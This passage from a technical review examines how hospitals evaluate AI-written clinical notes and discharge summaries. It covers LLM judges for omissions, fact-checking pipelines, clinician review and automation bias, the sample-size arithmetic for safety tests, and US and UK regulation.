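| The same question and a large allowance for reasoning | 0.67 |
| The question, the list and the allowance | 0.70 |
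| A separate verdict for each fact on a list | 0.79 |

Giving the judge a list of facts closes about a third of the gap between asking an open question and asking for a separate verdict on each fact. Most of the improvement comes from requiring an answer on every fact. Judges are good at questions about whether something is present, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

Fox and colleagues turned this into a pipeline with three main steps. A model first lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks the note for each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

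The rule for flagging a note matters as much as the checks on its facts. Sound notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes the percentage. When the researchers flagged notes with a low percentage, they caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. When they used the same check results to flag any note missing a critical fact, they caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

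The automatic rewriting also produced a simpler alternative, a prompt that had the judge list the transcript's facts and check them one by one in a single answer. This prompt did badly when the judge had no room to reason. With a large reasoning allowance, the judge gave almost every sound note a perfect 10, so any lower score could count as a flag.

The benchmark favours both methods to some extent, because its makers also built the notes by listing facts, partly with the same models. They respond that a cruder fact-checking recipe, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, discriminated about as well as their pipeline. A physician on the team also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best open-question judge disagreed, without knowing which method gave which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small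 and the only reader was an author.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

In the census of commercial scribes, 87 of 565 notes had a verified omission. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes lack something important. Over the whole benchmark, the pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the notes without one. The single prompt caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. The table applies these rates, and those of the best-scoring open-question judge, to these 1,000 notes.

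| Check | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Unflagged notes that still have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 13 | 141 | 55 | 19% | 15.1% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 38 | 116 | 23 | 62% | 12.4% |
| Single prompt | 57 | 97 | 52 | 52% | 10.9% |

Of these notes, 15.4% contain an omission, and 12.4% of those the pipeline passes still do. Either method is useful as an extra check, but a doctor who skips the usual review because no flag appeared would be taking nearly the same risk as with no automatic check.

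The flags also differ in how much checking they require. The pipeline names the missing fact, so a doctor can check 61 specific points, such as whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin. The single prompt returns only a number below 10, so a doctor would have to compare 109 notes with their transcripts. The single prompt costs about $0.05 a note, against $0.45 for the pipeline, but its published detection rate is based on the majority result of three runs. If the $0.05 covers only one run, the real cost would be about $0.15 a note.

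Both methods do better on serious omissions. The pipeline caught 39.7% of the critical ones and the single prompt caught 58.9%. They rarely catch an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. These omissions lose less information, but a doctor who reads only one part of the note can still miss the fact. The pipeline is also weak on invented content, with a D of 0.66, because adding a false statement doesn't remove any facts. A hospital would need to run an ordinary judge alongside it.

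### The thresholds on real vendor notes

These rates all come from notes with one planted omission or none. Fox and colleagues also ran the methods, with their thresholds unchanged, on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission recorded in the census, and 174 had no error of any kind recorded there.

| Check | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 29.9% | 9.8% |
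| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

At these rates, the single prompt would flag about half of the 1,000 notes (131 correctly and 374 wrongly), and the pipeline would flag about 270 (80 correctly and 190 wrongly). Most of these flags would be wrong, so few clinics would keep using either check.

The thresholds failed because real notes leave out more facts than the benchmark notes do. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each vendor note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark, although it checked about the same number of facts per note. The census used strict standards and probably missed some omissions, so some alarms counted as false may be correct, and the true false-alarm rates could be lower than those in the table.

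With a stricter threshold that flagged only scores below 8, the single prompt had a 32.2% detection rate and a 5.2% false-alarm rate. The researchers chose that threshold on the same 261 notes, so it may work less well on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, which suggests a clinic would have to set its own threshold for each product, using notes that people have already checked.

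The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its flagging thresholds. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named the same missing fact as the census, judging by overlap in wording.

### Do models and clinicians miss the same things?

In the pipeline, a model decides which of the facts listed from a transcript matter. The physician on the team graded ten facts that had triggered a flag. Only one seemed critical on a first, blind reading. After a second reading with more context, six seemed critical, and all ten seemed clinically relevant.

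In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three judge models could detect incomplete chatbot answers to patients, rather than incomplete summaries. They used two collections and gave the judges instructions that ranged from a simple three-point scale to a detailed checklist. The AUC, the probability that an incomplete answer gets a worse score than a complete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

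The judge and the clinician often gave different reasons for calling the same answer incomplete. A second model compared 8,725 such cases and found that the two cited the same omission in only 24.6% and had no reasons in common in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician cited a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge cited missing advice on when to stop and seek care. Revising the answer to follow the judge's comments would have made it longer without addressing the clinician's concern.

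Model-written checklists didn't help here, with an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51. The task differs from the one in the omission benchmark, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In that benchmark, a model can copy the facts that a note should record from the transcript. Here, it has to decide from general knowledge what a complete answer to a patient's question includes. Summarization falls somewhere between the two. The facts are all in the source text, but a week of hospital notes holds far too many for one page, so someone has to choose which to include.

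### Learning from clinicians' older summaries

Doctors have written discharge summaries for decades, so hospitals have a large record of what doctors choose to include. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) use these summaries to train a detector for omissions in the brief hospital course.

One study used 5,000 internal-medicine stays at one academic hospital, with about 580 sentences of notes per stay. GPT-5-mini compared every sentence with the hospital course the doctor wrote, and labelled 5.9% of the sentences as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. A much smaller model was then trained to predict, from a sentence and its context, whether a doctor's summary would reflect it.

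For a new stay, this small model ranks all the sentences. The 100 highest-ranked go to a large language model, which checks whether the AI-written hospital course covers each one:

candidate omissions = the 100 highest-ranked sentences − those that the summary covers

Like the pipeline for scribe notes, OmitEHR turns one open question into many narrow ones. But past doctors, rather than a model's prompt, determine what goes on the list, and the number of checks is always 100, however long the patient's stay. Screening one summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini as the checker or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking a language model to rate every sentence as well cost about six times as much.

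Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 stays. For each stay, they gave two clinicians the top ten candidates from OmitEHR and the top ten from the more expensive method, without telling them which method had produced which candidate. Both methods used the more expensive checker.

| Of 250 candidates from each method | OmitEHR | Language model rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
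| At least one clinician confirmed a meaningful omission | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Both clinicians did | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

A doctor who reads ten suggestions from OmitEHR would find three worth acting on if both clinicians have to agree, or six if one is enough. Half of the confirmed omissions were supported by only one clinician. The other method did as well on the top suggestion but worse further down the list.

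The review included no control sentences that were clearly unimportant or already in the summary, so it is unclear how readily the clinicians would have approved any plausible suggestion. Each candidate also came with a short explanation written by a model, which could have made it more persuasive. The study measured only how many suggestions were right. Counting the omissions that OmitEHR misses would require clinicians to read whole records. It certainly misses some, because the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those that the labels marked as reflected in the doctor's summary.

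The labels are another weak point. Two clinicians who labelled 300 sentences agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65, but GPT-5-mini's kappa with each of them was only 0.45 and 0.41. The small model therefore learned GPT-5-mini's judgments of what doctors had included.

More fundamentally, OmitEHR learned from what doctors wrote, which may differ from what they should have written. Suppose a CT scan for a suspected clot in the lung also shows a small nodule. If busy doctors tended to describe the clot and forget the nodule, a model trained on their summaries would rank the nodule low, and OmitEHR would not flag its omission when a reminder is most useful. The summaries used for training may also be poor, as the low ratings for the doctors' originals in the Boston study suggest.

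The summaries also reflect one department's habits at one time. An important sentence about a new drug may rank low because no older summary mentions the drug. Retraining on newer summaries would help only if doctors still write them. Once a model drafts most hospital courses, the training data will contain the same omissions the detector is meant to find.

### Facts chosen by clinicians

A clinician can also name the important facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) tested this method, called MedFactEval, on 30 hospital stays. For each stay, senior physicians chose three facts that a good discharge summary must include, such as a follow-up visit to remove a small skin cancer. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI-written summary contained each fact.

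Seven physicians judged the same facts in 60 summaries, and their majority judgment served as the standard. On the 30 summaries written with GPT-4o, the ten models agreed with this standard at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician measured against the other six. On the 30 written with DeepSeek-R1, the models reached 0.75, only slightly better than a single physician. Language models can evidently take over the task of checking for a named fact, which fits the omission benchmark results.

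When GPT-4o wrote a discharge summary from all the notes with one prompt, it included only 48% of the facts that physicians considered essential. A longer procedure, which started from two notes, added the others in order and then removed unsupported claims, raised this to 65%.

The physicians picked their facts from the discharge summaries that doctors had originally written, sometimes from a model's suggestions, so the test may miss the same kinds of facts as OmitEHR's training data. For daily use, Grolleau and colleagues plan to have the patient's own clinician name a few facts and the models check the draft for them. This takes little time and uses knowledge of the patient that no older summary contains. But the check can't detect the omission of a fact that the clinician didn't list. If the clinician names the clot, the new blood thinner and the follow-up appointment, a draft with all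 three will pass even if it leaves out the nodule.

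## Review by clinicians and the size of a local test

Automatic checks miss most omissions, so hospitals still rely on the clinician who reads the draft and signs it. This works only if clinicians can spot the errors and take the time to look for them. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainee doctors should use AI scribes, argues that the published evidence addresses neither condition. Studies of scribes in daily use mostly measure documentation time and workload.

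### Replies with planted errors

The most direct test is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages rather than summaries. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained either a factual error or an omission that could harm the patient. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether they had corrected the errors.

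On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Since 65% to 75% of the physicians missed each error, roughly a quarter to a third must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that the doctor checked the text.

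The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox and colleagues point out, whereas LLM judges do much worse on omissions. This is surprising, because people who write about scribes usually expect omissions to be harder for clinicians to catch too. But with only four faulty drafts, there were at most three examples of either kind, so the result may depend on how conspicuous those particular errors were. Omissions may also be easier to catch in a reply to a patient's message, which is short enough to reread while checking, than in a discharge summary, where a doctor would have to notice what is missing from a week of notes.

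### Less editing does not mean fewer errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't apply to notes, because the radiologists were rating images and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong, but they do show that experience gives only partial protection.

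*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* describes a study at NYU Langone Health in New York in which ten residents edited pairs of hospital courses, one written by a physician and one by a language model, with three minutes for each edit. Eight hospitalists then rated the edited texts. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the residents changed a smaller share of the model's texts, but the hospitalists found more inaccuracies in them. Trust in AI can't explain this, because the residents didn't know which texts the model had written. Fluent writing and the time limit are more likely causes.

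Software can easily measure how much of a draft doctors edit by comparing it with the signed note. The NYU result shows why this share is a poor measure of quality. It falls when the drafts improve, but also when doctors stop reading carefully.

Stanford tested drafted hospital courses in patient care, using a tool from the same project as the fact-checking method of Grolleau and colleagues. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 hospitalists used hospital courses written with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 384 discharges, they used the model's text in 57% of their final notes, according to epocrates. Reviewers gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, rating 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm. The hospitalists' average burnout score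 fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The doctors thought that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the time logs showed three minutes at best (Stanford, 2026). The researchers attribute the gap to revising a text feeling like less work than writing one. Other estimates of the time saved are also small. In a study that TechTarget covers, AI drafts cut the time to reply to a patient by about 20 seconds, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing may take longer than writing the reply. In simulations, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a scribe's draft note, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology. A doctor who checks every statement against the record will save less time than one who skims, so a hospital shouldn't assume it can have both the full time saving and a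 careful review.

Review can work well, however. *For the record* also cites a study of notes produced by speech-recognition software, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a doctor who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain. Reviewers have neither advantage when they check a fluent summary of notes that other people wrote.

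### Why a hospital has to use its own notes

A public dataset can help a hospital rule out a weak model, but the hospital will use a whole product, which also includes a prompt, a program that fetches notes from the patient's record, and often a template for the output. Any of these can introduce errors. For example, if the program skips physiotherapists' notes, the summary may omit that a patient keeps falling, and a test on ready-made source texts would not reveal the omission.

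Notes also differ by date and hospital. MIMIC-III is too old to show how a model handles recent drugs, and a model's scores can halve from one hospital to the next.

Before using a product, a hospital should therefore test it on recent notes from the departments that want it, with the same setup its staff will use. Reviewers should compare each summary with the full record and grade the errors. The doctors who will sign the drafts should also review a set in which some drafts contain planted errors, so the hospital can measure how many errors they miss. A team at the University of Colorado's medical campus chose a suitable range of patients, according to CU Anschutz's *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization*. The 200 patients came from 11 specialties, and each had at least three earlier visits. The team generated more than 750 summaries, and clinicians answered over 8,000 questions about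 the summaries, each working alone.

### How many clean summaries are enough

Suppose that reviewers check n randomly chosen summaries and find no harmful error. If the true share of summaries with a harmful error is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test can't exclude, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

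The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Summaries checked, none with a harmful error | Highest true rate that the test can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A test of 100 summaries with no harmful errors is thus compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would be 600 patients a year at a hospital with 20,000 discharges. To show that the rate is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 summaries without a harmful error. The Stanford pilot found no severe harm in 100 summaries, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and one case of moderate harm, which is compatible with a rate of up to 4.7%. Both limits assume that the 100 summaries were a random sample of the discharges.

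Ten of the human evaluations reviewed by Bednarczyk and colleagues used only 2 to 50 documents. Even if such a study found no harmful summaries, the true rate of harmful summaries could be as high as 5.8% with 50 documents, and far higher with fewer. With 130 documents, the minimum cited in the review, it could still be as high as 2.3%.

A sample large enough to compare the average quality of summaries can be much too small to show that a tool is safe. Researchers need about 34 pairs of summaries to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power. But if they find no harmful errors in 34 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 8.4%.

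A tool that meets the 1% target can still fail a test of 299 summaries by chance. If its true rate of harmful errors is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through all 299 without one. With one harmful error, the hospital would need 473 summaries to show a rate below 1%, and with two it would need 628. The hospital has to choose the number in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it adds summaries until the result looks good.

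Reviewers also miss errors. If they find only a share s of the harmful ones, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If reviewers catch one third of errors (s = 1/3), as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, finding no errors in 300 summaries shows only that the error rate is below about 3%. The hospital would need 900 such summaries to show that the rate is below about 1%. Reviewers with the full record and enough time should catch more errors than busy doctors. The hospital can measure s by planting known errors among the test summaries and counting the share that reviewers find.

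The limit applies to the whole sample, not to each part of it. If the 300 summaries come from ten departments with 30 each, finding no errors in one department's summaries is still consistent with an error rate as high as 9.5% there. A hospital that expects more errors on one ward, for example because its patients have long stays, needs a larger sample from that ward.

### What the test protocol should state

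Two recent documents list what researchers and hospitals should decide and report. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* is a checklist of 24 items that 11 specialists agreed on unanimously. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US membership organisation, covers discharge summaries. The table combines points from both with the arithmetic above, and its examples are invented.

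| Decision | Example for discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Audience and purpose | A family doctor who takes over the patient's drugs and follow-up |
| Sampling of notes | 300 random discharges from the past three months, with no exclusions for length |
| Blinding | Raters see the model's and the doctors' summaries in random order, without labels |
| Raters | Two doctors from outside the ward judge every summary, and a third settles disputes |
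| Severity grades | "Harmful" means that the error could change treatment if nobody corrects it |
| Repeated runs | Ten drafts from each of 30 notes, with the same prompt and model version |

A test should first define the summary's purpose, because a rater can't otherwise tell an omission from a sensible cut. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives examples from specialists: a radiology summary must keep the site and size of a finding, and an oncology discharge summary must keep the tumour's stage and the type of operation. CHAI names the clinician as the main reader of a discharge summary and the patient as the second. A hospital that sends the same text to both should test it with both.

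*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* sets a minimum of two independent experts for each review. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026) shows how unreliable one rater's opinion can be. In that study, 31 clinicians at hospitals and family practices around Ghent each judged the same 30 summaries of Dutch discharge letters. The median kappa between pairs of raters was 0.36. Raters agreed least about the medication section, which also had the most hallucinations.

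The same study reports an intraclass correlation of 0.945, which sounds like near-perfect agreement. If this figure describes the average of all 31 raters, the reliability of a single rater is:

0.945 / (31 − 30 × 0.945) = 0.36

This matches the kappa, so both numbers may reflect the same moderate agreement. If one rater has a reliability of 0.36, the average of two raters would have a reliability of 0.53, and the average of five would have 0.74. Two raters are therefore the minimum, and a report should state the reliability of both a single rater and the group.

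The San Francisco comparison in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* is a useful example of how to blind reviewers and rate the severity of errors. Twenty-two attending physicians reviewed 100 pairs of narratives without knowing whether a physician or a model had written each one. Two reviewers judged each pair and scored errors for potential harm. Scoring each error separately makes it possible to record a danger that appears in both summaries, which the Stanford harm analysis could not do.

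For overall quality, CHAI recommends the PDQI-9, a nine-item questionnaire for rating clinical notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduces the PDSQI-9, a newer version for model-written summaries. Either questionnaire can show which of two tools writes better summaries, but a good average score can hide a rare dangerous error, so a hospital should also count harmful errors. CHAI also recommends DocLens, which extracts facts from an expert's summary and checks whether the model's summary contains them, so its score depends on the quality of the expert's summary. CHAI advises against using BLEU and ROUGE to measure overall quality.

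Generating several summaries of the same note shows how much a model's output varies. CHAI suggests 25 runs, but its instructions are ambiguous. They mention multiple generations and then describe running DocLens 25 times on the same summary, which measures variation in the scoring, not in the summaries. To find out whether the model omits an allergy from one draft in ten, the hospital has to generate new drafts, but these don't count as new patients in the sample-size calculation. Ten drafts from each of 30 notes provide much less information about rare errors than one draft from each of 300.

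CHAI also advises comparing results between patient groups, but its framework's section on monitoring after deployment is still blank. The checklist has limitations too. It treats a pilot in real care as optional, all of its panel members work in one country, and nobody has yet formally tested it on published studies. Its developers wanted a checklist because 98% of the 216 papers they reviewed cited no reporting standard.

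### Medical devices or office software?

Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom mostly do not regulate tools that only summarise if a clinician reviews the result. US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional review the basis of any recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

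A tool that drafts a radiology impression with a specific diagnosis meets these criteria less clearly. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes this example from the 6 January 2026 version of the guidance, which the FDA replaced on 29 January. The agency placed such tools under enforcement discretion, meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft.

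NHS England's guidance of April 2025 classed scribes that summarise as medical devices, according to PharmiWeb. The British position changed on 29 July 2026, when the UK's medicines and devices regulator, MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under it, a product that drafts a visit note or discharge summary for a clinician to review is not a device. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself, or if the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis, even if the software is identical. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar tools could face different rules because of their marketing. By August, England's health safety investigation body, HSSIB, had also opened an investigation, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

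The British exemption depends on the clinician's review, the step where physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors. It also leaves hospitals largely responsible for testing the summary-only tools they buy. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, states that users remain responsible for checking every output before anyone relies on it and that boards must consider automation bias. The letter also advises hospitals to secure the right to audit a product's performance and to manage the risks when the vendor updates the model.
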